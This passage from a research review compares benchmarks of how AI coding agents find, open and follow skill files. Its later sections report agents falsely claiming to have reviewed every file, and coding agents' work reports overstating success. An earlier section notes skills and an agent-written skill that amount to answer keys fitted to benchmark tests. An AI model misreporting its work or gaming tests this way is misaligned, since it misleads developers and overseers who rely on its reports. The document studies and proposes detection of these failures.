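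Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring contributors to write skills independently of the tasks and by running automatic checks for leaked solutions. But in the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found that successful skills often included the exact file format that the tests check. A skill can therefore apply to a whole class of problems and still suit one benchmark task unusually well.

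Results are a little more encouraging on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks designed without skills in mind. Public skills raised the pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% for Opus and from 46.6% to 50.6% for Kimi, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. The gains of about 4 points could be due to chance, but SkillsBench results may understate how much public skills help with ordinary work.

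### Rewriting skills for the task at hand

The study also tested two ways of repairing the skills the search found. In the first, an agent reads all five skills and tries to do the task with them, in the task's environment but without access to its tests. It notes which advice worked, then writes new skills that keep the useful parts, correct errors and add what it learned. A new run then attempts the task with the rewritten skills.

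Rewriting the retrieved skills helped in one Terminal-Bench task, which was about splitting a neural network's calculations across several processors. The search found two useful skills, but the agent opened only one, and the agent's program failed with more than one processor. After the rewriting agent combined the relevant parts of both into a single skill, the next program passed every test.

| Skills found by search | Model | Before | Rewritten for the task | Rewritten in advance |
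|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, purpose-made included | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | 48.2% | 42.0% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 33.5% | 26.7% | – |
| | Qwen3.5 | 26.7% | 30.8% | 26.2% |
| SkillsBench, purpose-made removed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 19.8% | 23.1% | – |
| | Qwen3.5 | 19.7% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 50.6% | 56.2% | – |
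| | Qwen3.5 | 44.2% | 49.1% | 44.9% |

Rewriting skills for the task raised the pass rate in seven of nine comparisons. Opus regained most of the pass rate it had lost since the free-choice condition, and all three models improved on Terminal-Bench. Kimi, however, lost 6.8 points on SkillsBench while the share of its runs that loaded skills rose from 70% to 95%. Liu, Ji and colleagues suggest that Kimi misjudged which skills were useful.

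With the purpose-made skills removed, rewriting also raised the rate at which Opus loaded general skills from 16% to 61%, but its pass rate didn't improve. The general skills probably lacked the knowledge the tasks required.

The study describes rewriting as a multiplier of existing quality, meaning that it helps more when the retrieved skills are already good. GPT-5.4 rated how well each set of retrieved skills covered its task, from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.8 to 4.1 on Terminal-Bench and on SkillsBench with purpose-made skills included, and 3.3 to 3.5 on SkillsBench with them removed. The idea is sensible and fits the results for Opus well, but Kimi showed the opposite pattern. As a result, the average gain from rewriting across the three models was similar on SkillsBench with the purpose-made skills (1.8 points) and without them (1.5 points).

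A more basic problem with the comparison is that rewriting includes a full attempt at the task. It therefore uses much more compute than an ordinary run, and the new skills can include whatever the agent learned in that attempt. An agent that tried the task without any public skills and left notes for the next run might have produced some of the same gain, but the study didn't test this.

Li and colleagues had agents write skills from scratch. These skills lowered pass rates by 8 to 12 points compared with no skills, for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Agents often never opened the skills they had written. In the clearest success, Opus 4.7 wrote what was effectively an answer key for one task, listing the faulty parts of the app it had to fix and every page element that the tests would check.

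### Rewriting skills in advance

The less demanding repair improves each skill before the task is known. The rewriting agent invents requests that the skill might serve, runs an agent on them with and without the skill, compares the results, and revises the text. The owner of a collection could do this once for many users.

Rewriting each skill on its own produced small, uneven gains, averaging 1.3 points over the six comparisons for Opus and Qwen. Kimi was left out because its harness couldn't run the additional agents that the method needs. This kind of rewriting can correct mistakes and make the text clearer, but it can't combine two skills or pick out the part that a particular task needs. When the collection included the purpose-made skills, Opus's loading rate fell from 44% to 33% after rewriting.

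The test may understate the benefit of this method because the researchers rewrote only the skills that the search had already found, so better names and descriptions could not improve the search itself. Rewriting all 34,198 skills would have cost too much.

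## The Skill-Use benchmark: opening, following and leaving a skill alone

Skill-Use, a benchmark that Han and colleagues published in August 2026, separately scores whether an agent opens a skill and whether it follows it. The benchmark pairs 79 real skills with 177 tasks in nine domains, such as databases, security and document processing. They tested eight models, each in both Claude Code and Codex. In a smaller test, they checked whether agents leave a skill alone when the task doesn't need it.

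### What the benchmark scores

Han and colleagues began with 105,586 public skills on GitHub and looked for instructions that a good model wouldn't follow by default. They dropped any requirement that a strong model would meet when given only the task, without the skill. For example, most models have learned that a web service should limit how many requests it accepts. But a skill might require a separate limit for each user instead of each IP address, with a particular threshold, and an agent that hasn't read the skill is unlikely to get both right.

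Each task has a hidden scoring sheet with about seven items on average. An agent gets no credit for merely saying that it did something. Where possible, code checks an item against the log of tool calls or the files the agent produced. GPT-5.4 judges the rest from the same evidence, answering one yes-or-no question at a time.

The sheet produces three measures. Trigger, or g, is 1 if the agent opened the relevant skill and 0 if it didn't. Compliance, or C, is the weighted share of the skill's required actions that the agent carried out. Boundary, or B, is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that it respected. The overall Skill-Use score combines them:

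```
SU = g × (0.7 × C + 0.3 × B)
```

An agent that opens the skill, carries out 60% of the required actions and respects 70% of the prohibitions scores 0.42 + 0.21, or 0.63. An agent that did the same work without opening the skill would score 0. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the models rank in the same order if Compliance has a weight of 0.5 or 0.75.

Skill-Use doesn't count whether the agent completed the task. Han and colleagues recorded that separately.

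### Opening a skill and following it

The best score was 0.613, by GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. The table shows how often each model opened the relevant skill, and its Compliance in the runs where it did:

| Model | Opened, Claude Code | Opened, Codex | Compliance once opened, Claude Code | Compliance once opened, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.6% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
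| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 83.3% | 86.4% | 59.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 68.4% | 59.0% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7% | 70.6% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 59.9% |

In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 opened the skill in about 97% of runs but carried out only about 60% of what it required. GLM-5.1 opened it in a third of runs and then followed it as well as Opus 4.8 did. GLM's low overall score therefore comes almost entirely from skills it never opened. (The comparison may flatter GLM a little, since a model that rarely opens skills may do so mainly on the most obvious tasks.)

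The paper's averages imply that, in Claude Code, the four models at the bottom of the table met about 37% of a skill's requirements in the runs where they hadn't opened it. Their Compliance was 20 to 27 points higher in the runs where they had. The screening evidently left in a fair number of requirements that an agent can meet without the skill.

Han and colleagues also report that Boundary was higher than Compliance for every model in both harnesses, and conclude that models avoid forbidden actions more reliably than they complete a procedure. That conclusion seems too generous to the models. By the same rough calculation, those four models respected about 60% of the prohibitions without having read them, presumably because they weren't going to do the forbidden thing anyway. When Kimi did open the skill in Claude Code, it respected only 46% of the prohibitions, which is lower than its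 Compliance score.

Agents had the highest Compliance with skills for file processing, databases and data science, which tend to name a tool or a file format. Compliance was lower with skills for business analysis and software architecture, where the procedures are more open-ended.

Scores for individual runs are noisy. When Han and colleagues had the judge score the same 83 runs three times, a run's Skill-Use score varied with a standard deviation of 0.14. Averages over 177 tasks are much steadier, but the three best models in Claude Code scored between 0.597 and 0.613, too close to rank.

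### The same model in two harnesses

GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek opened the relevant skill about twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code. The two Claude models opened it less often in Codex, with Opus 4.7 falling from 97% in Claude Code to 84% in Codex. A developer who tested a model in only one of these harnesses could easily misjudge how well it recognises a relevant skill.

How well the models followed skills also differed between harnesses. GPT-5.5 opened skills equally often in both, but its Compliance was 13 points lower in Codex, which is odd because Codex is OpenAI's own harness. Qwen's Compliance halved, and its runs were the shortest of any model in Codex, so it often seems to have read the skill and then done little with it. Han and colleagues call a run a "sham trigger" if the agent opens the skill but scores below 0.3 on Compliance.

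The experiment doesn't explain why the harness matters so much. Claude Code has a dedicated Skill tool, while Codex gives the model a path to read, and their system prompts differ. Han and colleagues also allowed 120 turns in Claude Code and 80 in Codex, which could have cut some long procedures short.

The size of the effect is uncertain for DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, because the paper gives two different Skill-Use scores for each in Claude Code. DeepSeek's score is 0.250 in one place and 0.195 in another, and the gaps for GLM and Qwen are similar. The lower scores fit the opening rates better and would make Codex's advantage larger for DeepSeek and GLM.

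A software fault can also look like a model's choice not to open a skill. Han and colleagues left out the Gemini models because the service that relayed requests renamed or dropped fields in the Skill tool, so the models couldn't call it. If the fault had gone unnoticed, the logs would have shown that the Gemini models never opened a skill, with no sign that they couldn't.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the harness matters. In *MedSkill-E²* (2026), which covers medical tasks, agents left to decide for themselves opened the skill in 12% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. But *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro opened almost no skills in any harness, and that only GPT-5.5 in Codex opened them consistently. That paper concludes that the model's ability matters most. The same DeepSeek model opened skills in 65%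 of Han and colleagues' Codex runs, so a harness that helps on one set of tasks may make little difference on another. The auditing agents also had 83 skills to choose from.

### With the full text already in the prompt

Han and colleagues ran each model in Codex a second time with the whole skill in its initial instructions, to separate recognising a skill from following it. This raised the overall scores, mostly for models that had seldom opened skills and hardly at all for those that had already opened nearly all of them.

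The improvement came almost entirely from Trigger. Among runs that counted as using the skill in both versions, the scores were about the same. Trigger is an awkward measure here, because an agent that already has the text has no reason to retrieve the file. Putting a skill in the prompt helps when agents would otherwise miss it, but does little about the 40% or so of requirements that they skip after reading them.

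Skills with abstract names, such as `tdd`, `moltbook-validator` and `structured-autonomy-plan`, gained the most. Those with clear keywords in their names gained little, and some did worse. This matters when Claude Code trims long lists, because a skill that has lost its description must be chosen by its name alone.

Missed skills were also the main error when Han and colleagues enlarged a Claude Code library from 1 skill to 10, 20 and 30. Most of the drop came with the first nine additions, all chosen at random. Agents opened a wrong skill in at most a few percent of runs, and it was mainly a skill with a broad description, such as `test-driven-development` or `software-architecture`.

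Han and colleagues describe this as an initial drop rather than a steady decline. One possible reason is that when only one skill is listed, the agent may take this as a hint that someone installed it for the task. Adding nine random skills would remove the hint, and adding twenty more would change little.

### When half-following a skill is worse than not using it

Agents that opened a skill but followed only part of it often did worse than agents without it. Han and colleagues took 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the relevant skill, and paired each with a run by the same model on the same task with no skills installed. The skill lowered task completion when the Skill-Use score was below about 0.5 and raised it when the score was higher. An agent that respects 70% of the prohibitions scores 0.5 if it carries out about 41% of the required actions. All eight models averaged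 above the break-even score in the Claude Code runs where they opened the skill.

Han and colleagues suggest that an agent that half-follows a skill commits to the skill's tools or format but doesn't finish the procedure. The result is neither the output the skill describes nor what the model would have produced by itself. This is plausible, and it would mean that getting a weak model to open more skills could make its work worse.

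Bad luck could also produce some of this pattern. An agent that gets stuck halfway through a task will score badly on both following the skill and completing the task, while its paired run without the skill will usually be ordinary. Pairing controls for task difficulty but not for this kind of bad luck. A better test would be to give agents deliberately shortened skills and measure whether half a procedure does more harm than none.

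*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) found examples of both. Agents did worse with the skill than without it in 87 of 947 paired cases. Some of these were unstable runs, including one that produced nothing to score. In others, the agent found or tried to read the skill, then gave a truncated answer or skipped the checking.

### Tasks that don't need the skill

Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks to measure how often agents load skills they don't need. Each task overlapped with a skill in subject, but its requested output didn't need the skill's procedure. The researchers ran six models on these tasks in Claude Code. A model's avoidance score is the share of tasks on which it didn't load the skill.

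Models with higher Skill-Use scores tended to have lower avoidance scores. Han and colleagues conclude that skill use and restraint are separate abilities.

The appendix shows how small the differences were. On 44 of the 53 tasks, all six models did the same thing. They all avoided the skill when the request contained a clear mismatch, such as the name of a different software framework. They all opened it on some requests for documents whose topic matched the skill's. Only nine tasks separated the models:

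| Task | Models that opened the skill needlessly |
|---|---|
| `docs_only_negative` | GPT-5.5 |
| `api_security_inventory` | Opus 4.7 |
| `frontend_backend` | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| `go_release_note` | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| `airflow_release_notes` | Opus 4.7 |
| `reading_inventory` | GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 |
| `python_email` | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| `warehouse_inventory_note` | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 |
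| `crypto_market_landscape` | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill on seven of the nine tasks, GLM on two and the other three models on none. (The paper's count for `reading_inventory` is one lower than the number of models it names.) Any two models' avoidance scores therefore differ by at most seven tasks out of 53, or 13 points.

The negative relation also comes partly from how the measures are defined. An agent that opened every skill it saw would always have a Trigger of 1 and would never avoid anything, while an agent that opened nothing would have a perfect avoidance score and a Skill-Use score of 0. Models that differ only in how readily they open skills would show the same pattern. GLM avoided opening a skill on five more of these tasks than GPT-5.5 (9 points), but its rate of opening the skills it did need was 65 points lower. On these figures, GPT-5.5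 is much better at telling tasks that need a skill from tasks that don't.

The cause of the errors is clearer than the ranking. Most of them came from requests for a piece of writing about a subject that the skill covers. For example, a skill for writing Go programs might look relevant to a release note about a Go program because its description matches the subject, even though the skill contains nothing about release notes. The agent has to work out that the task is different.

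Skill authors can reduce this problem by testing and revising their descriptions. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that a skill triggers when it shouldn't if its description is too broad, and never triggers if the description is too narrow. Anthropic's tool for writing skills tests a description on sample requests and suggests changes. It improved triggering on five of six public skills for creating documents. The Agent Skills documentation recommends including near misses in such tests, which are requests that share keywords with the skill but shouldn't trigger it.

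Loading an unnecessary skill uses tokens even when it doesn't make the answer worse. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) ran 199 tasks with no skill, with the right skill and with a similar but unsuitable one, and found that the unsuitable skill often left correctness unchanged. A test that scores only final answers would count those loads as harmless. Relevant skills also use tokens needlessly when an agent could do without them. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), agents already succeeded at least 90% of the time without a skill on many of the tasks. On a third of those tasks, adding the skill raised token use by at least half and brought no improvement.

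A skill that an agent never opens might still change what the agent does, because the skill's description is in the prompt. Lee and colleagues plan to test this by checking whether a skill's presence makes agents run a project's tests or update its documentation when nobody asked them to.

### SkillCoach: five distractors

The SkillCoach paper (Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) also scored the stages of skill use separately, using 50 test tasks on which agents rarely succeed without the right skill. Each agent first had only the skills it needed, then those skills plus five distractors, three similar to the needed skills and two unrelated.

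| Model | Tasks passed | Selection score | Following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% → 80% | 100 → 90 | 87 → 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% → 76% | 100 → 96 | 80 → 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% → 70% | 98 → 78 | 73 → 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66% → 54% | 92 → 86 | 84 → 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32% → 26% | 88 → 66 | 40 → 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18% → 14% | 92 → 44 | 47 → 45 |

Most of the drops in tasks passed are tiny. Opus passed four fewer tasks and GPT-5.5 passed two fewer. But six of the seven models passed fewer tasks, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-4B, stayed at 8%, so the distractors probably did some harm. Selection scores fell more clearly, especially for the small Qwen models. Because these are F1 scores, they can't show whether missing skills or choosing distractors lowered them more.

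Gemini is an exception. Its selection score fell by 20 points, but it followed the procedures better than before and passed almost as many tasks. It may have opened extra skills besides the right ones, which would lower its selection score but still leave it with the skills it needed.

In a further test, models could list, search and read skills, and only had to find the right ones. Zhu and colleagues looked for the number of distractors at which a model's selection score first fell by 0.10 and stayed down. This was about 26 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 194 for Opus 4.7. At 50,000 distractors, GPT-5.5 still found at least one needed skill in 40% of cases and Opus in 60%. The shares of cases reported for the largest libraries are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten cases per size. The exact breakpoints therefore deserve little weight, since with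 ten cases one failure is enough to lower the score by 0.10.

Most models usually picked nothing when no skill applied, so over-use looks like less of a problem here than in Han and colleagues' results. But Zhu and colleagues' models could decline as one of their answers, while Han and colleagues' agents were working on a task. Han and colleagues also designed their requests to be confusing.

SkillCoach also provides evidence that models can learn to use skills better, especially from runs that used the skills properly as well as passing their tests. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on records of successful runs, and its pass rate with distractors rose from 14% to 18%. When they kept only the successful runs that had also used the skills properly, the pass rate rose to 32%. Without the check that the agent had followed the skill's main steps, it was only 16%.

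### Newer models and overlapping skills

The newest models often open skills readily. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), agents read a skill in 93% to 100% of their attempts at EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of business tasks. The models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a dedicated tool for reading skills. The setup differs from Skill-Use's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

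*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code with 312 pairs of skills that do the same job. Nearly one in four skills in public projects is installed alongside another that does the same job.

Adding a second skill to the library lowered the share of runs that used the first by 20 percentage points if the two did the same job, and by 6 points if they were unrelated. Agents used the unrelated skill in only 3% of runs, so when they didn't use the first skill, they usually opened nothing. Even one irrelevant skill can make an agent slightly less likely to load the one it needs, which fits the early drop in Han and colleagues' library test.

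The three models behaved very differently when both skills did the job. Haiku 4.5 used neither skill in 56% of runs. Opus 5 used neither in 16% and both in 37%, so when it used an unneeded skill, that skill was usually redundant rather than irrelevant. A smaller check in Codex, with GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models, found a similar drop in use of the first skill.

Task completion didn't fall when agents had two similar skills, but agents showed the behaviour specified only in the first skill 5.6 points less often. In one pair, the project's skill for saving a handoff note included a rule against changing the project's version history. With a similar skill also installed, Haiku 4.5 used the similar skill and committed the work, and the task still counted as complete.

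Yan and colleagues prevented most of this with a small program in the harness that blocked the first attempt to open the similar skill and pointed the model to the other one. The model switched in 96% of cases. But someone has to decide beforehand which skill the model should use, and a user may not know that there was a choice. Of the 113 runs where the similar skill replaced the original, only one ended with a reply that named the skill the agent had used.

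## MedSkill-E² and skill plans: when the model's account differs from its actions

Agents seldom name the skills they used in their replies, and when they do, the names may not match the log. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, GLM-5 worked on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. The library held 1,000 irrelevant skills, and GLM-5 was prompted to consider skills before starting work. It wrote "Let me load the relevant skills first" and listed `pid-controller` for the control loops, `vehicle-dynamics` for simulating the car's motion and `simulation-metrics` for calculating performance. It opened only `pid-controller`, and the run failed.

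The log counted both calls to the loading tool and direct reads of skill files, so GLM-5 opened neither of the other two skills, though both were relevant to the task. Liu and colleagues take the trace as further evidence that choosing skills competes with doing the task. It's also possible that the first skill gave the model enough to start on, and that it never went back to its list. The trace doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether loading the other two skills would have made the run succeed.

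In a second trace from the same test, MiniMax M2.5 had to make a chart with D3, a JavaScript library for graphics. Its plan covered exploring the data, downloading the library and adding interactive features, but mentioned no skills. The agent never opened the `d3-visualization` skill, and this run failed too. Comparing plans with logs would not have caught this missed skill, because the agent had not planned to use it.

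Two traces are too few to show how often agents abandon their plans. The average recall figures for this test can't show it either, because an unplanned load can offset a planned skill that the agent never opened.

An agent may discover while working that it doesn't need a skill it planned to use, so an abandoned plan isn't necessarily a false statement. A claim to have read a skill is about the past and can be checked against the log. An agent can also open a skill, truthfully report this, and then use some other method. *MedSkill-E²* has detailed evidence on skills that agents open but don't apply.

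### What operational support supplies

The study measures how much of a skill's benefit agents miss when they decide for themselves whether to use it. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, ran in both Claude Code and Codex, giving 18 model-and-tool combinations. Each combination attempted each of the 154 medical and biomedical tasks once under each of four conditions. Every task had one matching skill, and only the final answer counted towards the score.

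| Condition | What the agent receives | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | The task | 19.37% |
| Natural use | The task, with the skill available | 38.38% |
| General reminder | The same, plus encouragement to use relevant skills | 46.65% |
| Operational support | The same as natural use, plus instructions to read and apply the skill | 82.32% |

The support prompt tells the agent which skill to use. For the 113 tasks that came from public benchmarks, it also tells the agent to read the skill in full, find the procedure that applies and carry out its steps on the task's data, for example by extracting and converting the values for a calculation. For the other 41 tasks, which the researchers wrote, it tells the agent to read the main skill file and the reference files it points to. Neither version contains the answer or any medical knowledge.

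Support therefore determines which skill the agent uses, makes the agent read it and tells the agent to apply it. The 44-point gap between natural use and support combines failures at all three steps, but the logs help to separate them. Claude Code agents opened the skill in only 12% of runs without support, and 55 of the 57 points in their gap came from tasks on which they opened it only with support. Codex agents opened the skill far more often, and 13 of the 31 points in their gap came from tasks on which they opened it both with and without support.

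On tasks where Codex agents opened the skill in both conditions, they answered 64% correctly without support and 84% with it. In Claude Code, the figures were 69% and 85%. Without support, about a third of the answers were therefore wrong even though the agent had chosen to open the right skill.

The researchers looked for tasks that an agent, usually GLM-5.1, failed under natural use and completed with support, and they planned only one comparison for each pair of task and skill. This design builds a gap into the benchmark, so the 44-point gap is not an estimate for medical work in general. The researchers also write that the problem may not be widespread. Still, a gap appeared in all 18 combinations, from 8 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Codex to 73 for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code.

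### A rule that the model read and didn't use

One task is to calculate a patient's delta gap, which doctors use to interpret acid in the blood. The patient's sodium is 130, chloride 96 and bicarbonate 12. The anion gap is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate, or 22. The skill defines the delta gap as the anion gap minus 12, so the expected answer is 10.

Atria-Dawn-Preview, a science-oriented model, read this rule in Codex and called it "unambiguous". It then answered −2, using a formula it remembered from training. That formula takes the rise in the anion gap and subtracts the fall in bicarbonate. With a normal bicarbonate of 24, which the answer implies, the two calculations are:

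```
skill's rule:         22 − 12 = 10
remembered formula:  (22 − 12) − (24 − 12) = −2
```

With operational support, the same model followed the skill and answered 10. The remembered formula is a familiar definition, so −2 would look reasonable to a reader who hadn't seen the skill. The model was also right that the rule is unambiguous, and a developer reading the transcript would probably take that remark as a sign that the model was about to apply the rule.

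One pair of runs can't show how common this is. But delta gap calculations, including a version that corrects for the protein albumin, make up 68 of the 154 tasks, so the benchmark's averages may depend heavily on this one conflict between a skill and a remembered definition.

In other runs, agents went wrong at different points. On a task about genetic variants, the agent opened only the main skill file and answered incorrectly. With support, it also read five reference files and answered correctly. The log records the skill as opened in both runs, although the agent never saw the rule it needed in the first. In a run with Atria-Dawn, the later release of the same model, the agent used the correct count, six, in its Python code but gave three in its final answer.

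Much of the help that support provides can be written into the skill itself. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare runs with and without support and rewrite the skills based on the differences. On 87 new tasks for the same skills, GLM-5.2 in Claude Code then rose from 41% to 97% without any support. The new descriptions alone produced 85% of that gain. In a separate test that changed only the descriptions, agents opened the skill in every run, up from 62%.

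### False claims to have read a file

Studies of skills mostly record what agents open, and seldom check what agents later claim to have read. The closest evidence comes from agents reviewing ordinary files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five review jobs, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. All the files for a job fitted in the model's context window. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, and did not pressure it to exaggerate.

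The test of whether an agent had read a file was very lenient. A file counted as touched if a single line unique to that file appeared in the output of any tool call. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose that its review was incomplete.

The table gives results for six of the twelve models, with 100 runs each. The Claude models and Qwen ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Grok in Grok Build.

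| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Grok's accounts seldom contained a false claim, usually because they didn't mention the gap at all. Opus 5's accounts always addressed the gap, but more often with a false claim than with an admission.

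Agents that made these false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

These rates don't carry over directly to skills. A skill is often one short file, which leaves less to skip than a whole repository, and the agent reads it in order to do a task, whereas here the reading was the task. The results do show that when a current model says it has read a file, this is weak evidence that it did, even if nothing in the prompt encourages a false answer.

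Reports from real software work have similar problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for developers and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. That figure includes both claims that go beyond the evidence and claims that the evidence contradicts, so agents invented actions less often than that. In a separate collection of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. One agent, for instance, reported that its change ensured a database's tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them.

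Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the logs on its creation and optimisation tasks. Nine reports that claimed completion conflicted with the logs, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure did. If the same holds for skills, an agent's statement that it didn't open a skill deserves more trust than a statement that it did.

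### Matching the stated name to the log

The simplest way to check whether an agent loaded a skill is to look for it in the log. *How do you know Claude Code actually loaded your skill?* (rulestack, 2026) describes a team whose agent should load three project skills on every full run. Since late September, the team has checked the transcript instead of accepting the agent's claim that it read them.

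The check should count only successful loads. In *MedSkill-E²*, Qwen3.8 Max in Claude Code responded to the general reminder in 60 of 154 runs by trying to load skills that didn't exist. In one run it tried to load `acute_medical_calculator`, received the error "Unknown skill" and answered the question without looking for the real one. It never opened the right skill in 56 of the 60 runs, but a script that counted every call to the Skill tool would have recorded all 56 as skill use.

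The name must also match the skill that the task needed. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), agents working on car insurance, retail and hotel tasks often read only a skill meant for a different scope. A skill opened after the agent has finished its work can't have guided it, so *OpenSkillEval* records when agents first read a skill. On average, they did so after 4.4 steps by default and 3.3 when the prompt required them to use the skill.

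A missing entry is harder to interpret, because an agent can read a skill in ways the log doesn't cover. It might print the file with a shell command, search it for a phrase, or hand part of the job to a subagent, another instance of the model that works separately. Command-line tools often record a subagent's actions separately. In Smyth and colleagues' test, Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of its 100 runs, so the researchers had to merge those records into the main transcript before measuring anything. Otherwise, some true claims would have looked false. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* also doesn't treat missing log data as evidence that an agent read nothing.

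When a subagent reads the skill, the log supports the claim that "the skill was read". But the main agent, which writes the answer, learns what the skill contains only if the subagent passes it on.

A recorded load doesn't guarantee that the text stayed in the prompt, either. Claude Code is meant to put a skill's text back after compressing a long conversation. In *What survives /compact in Claude Code* (rulestack, 2026), the text went missing after two of eight compressions, both in sessions that the user had resumed from the command line. Eight trials are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a developer might want to check the prompt as well as the load event.

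### Looking for requirements that only the skill contains

The agent's work can also show whether it used the skill. The delta gap task is a good test because the skill's rule gives 10 and the familiar formula gives −2. An answer of 10 suggests that the agent applied the skill, whatever it wrote about its method.

In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) turn this idea into a systematic check by rewriting a skill's instructions as requirements of the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". A spreadsheet skill, for example, requires Excel formulas for calculated values. If the agent calculates the values in Python and pastes in the results, it fails that requirement, even if its final message says it followed the skill. If it never adds a calculated value, the requirement doesn't apply, and the run doesn't show whether the agent would follow it.

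That last case is very common. In SkillsBench runs from five combinations of agent and model, only 39% to 46% of the skills' requirements came up. An agent could ignore more than half of a skill without this check detecting it. The language model that assigned the labels agreed with human judges on about 82% of a sample, so the labels also contain errors.

A requirement is useful for this purpose only if the model wouldn't meet it anyway. It should also be absent from the skill's description, which the agent sees without opening anything. *MedSkill-E²* tested rewritten skills with their descriptions visible and their files blocked. Agents still answered 51% of the tasks correctly, compared with 92% when they could open the files. In some of those runs, the description may have supplied the deciding rule.

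A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a right one of whether an agent opened a skill. Atria answered −2 even though it had read the rule in the delta gap skill, and an agent that never opened the skill would probably give the same answer. Only the log shows which failure occurred. The skill needs a clearer description if the agent didn't open it, and firmer instructions in the file if it did.

### Comparing with a run that had no skill

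An agent's claim to have relied on a skill is doubtful if the agent does equally well without it. In *MedSkill-E²*, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code answered 28 of the 154 tasks correctly with the skills available and 31 without them. A developer could infer from these scores, even without a log, that GPT-5.5 was getting almost nothing from the skills.

The inference works only for averages over many runs. One success with the skill and one failure without it could easily be luck, so a single pair can't confirm what an agent said about a particular run. The comparison also misses skills that the agent followed faithfully but that didn't change the score, either because the agent already knew the procedure or because the procedure was no better than its own. *Skill Following* also uses paired runs, to measure whether a skill that the agent chose helped.

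Removing a skill also removes its description, so any difference includes whatever the agent learned from the description alone. Blocking the file but keeping the description is a cleaner test of whether the file mattered. In that test, the files accounted for 41 percentage points on the rewritten skills.

### Automating the comparison

Checking every report by hand would take too long, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It looks specifically for the kinds of error their study found, such as citing a test of something else as evidence. On 419 real reports it scored 93% on macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when prompted only to judge whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, even though it could search the same log.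 A similar tool could look for skills that an agent named but never opened, and for required steps that it skipped.

Such a tool is limited by the quality of the records it reads. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 claims that agents had themselves retracted, because the logs didn't show what state the work had been in.

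## Skill Following: does a skill the model chose help on that task?

An agent's log records which skills it opened, but not whether they helped. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park therefore ran every task twice, once with a tool that let the model search a skill library and once without it. Some models that seemed to benefit from the skills they fetched did better on the same tasks without them.

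### Why fetched and skipped tasks aren't comparable

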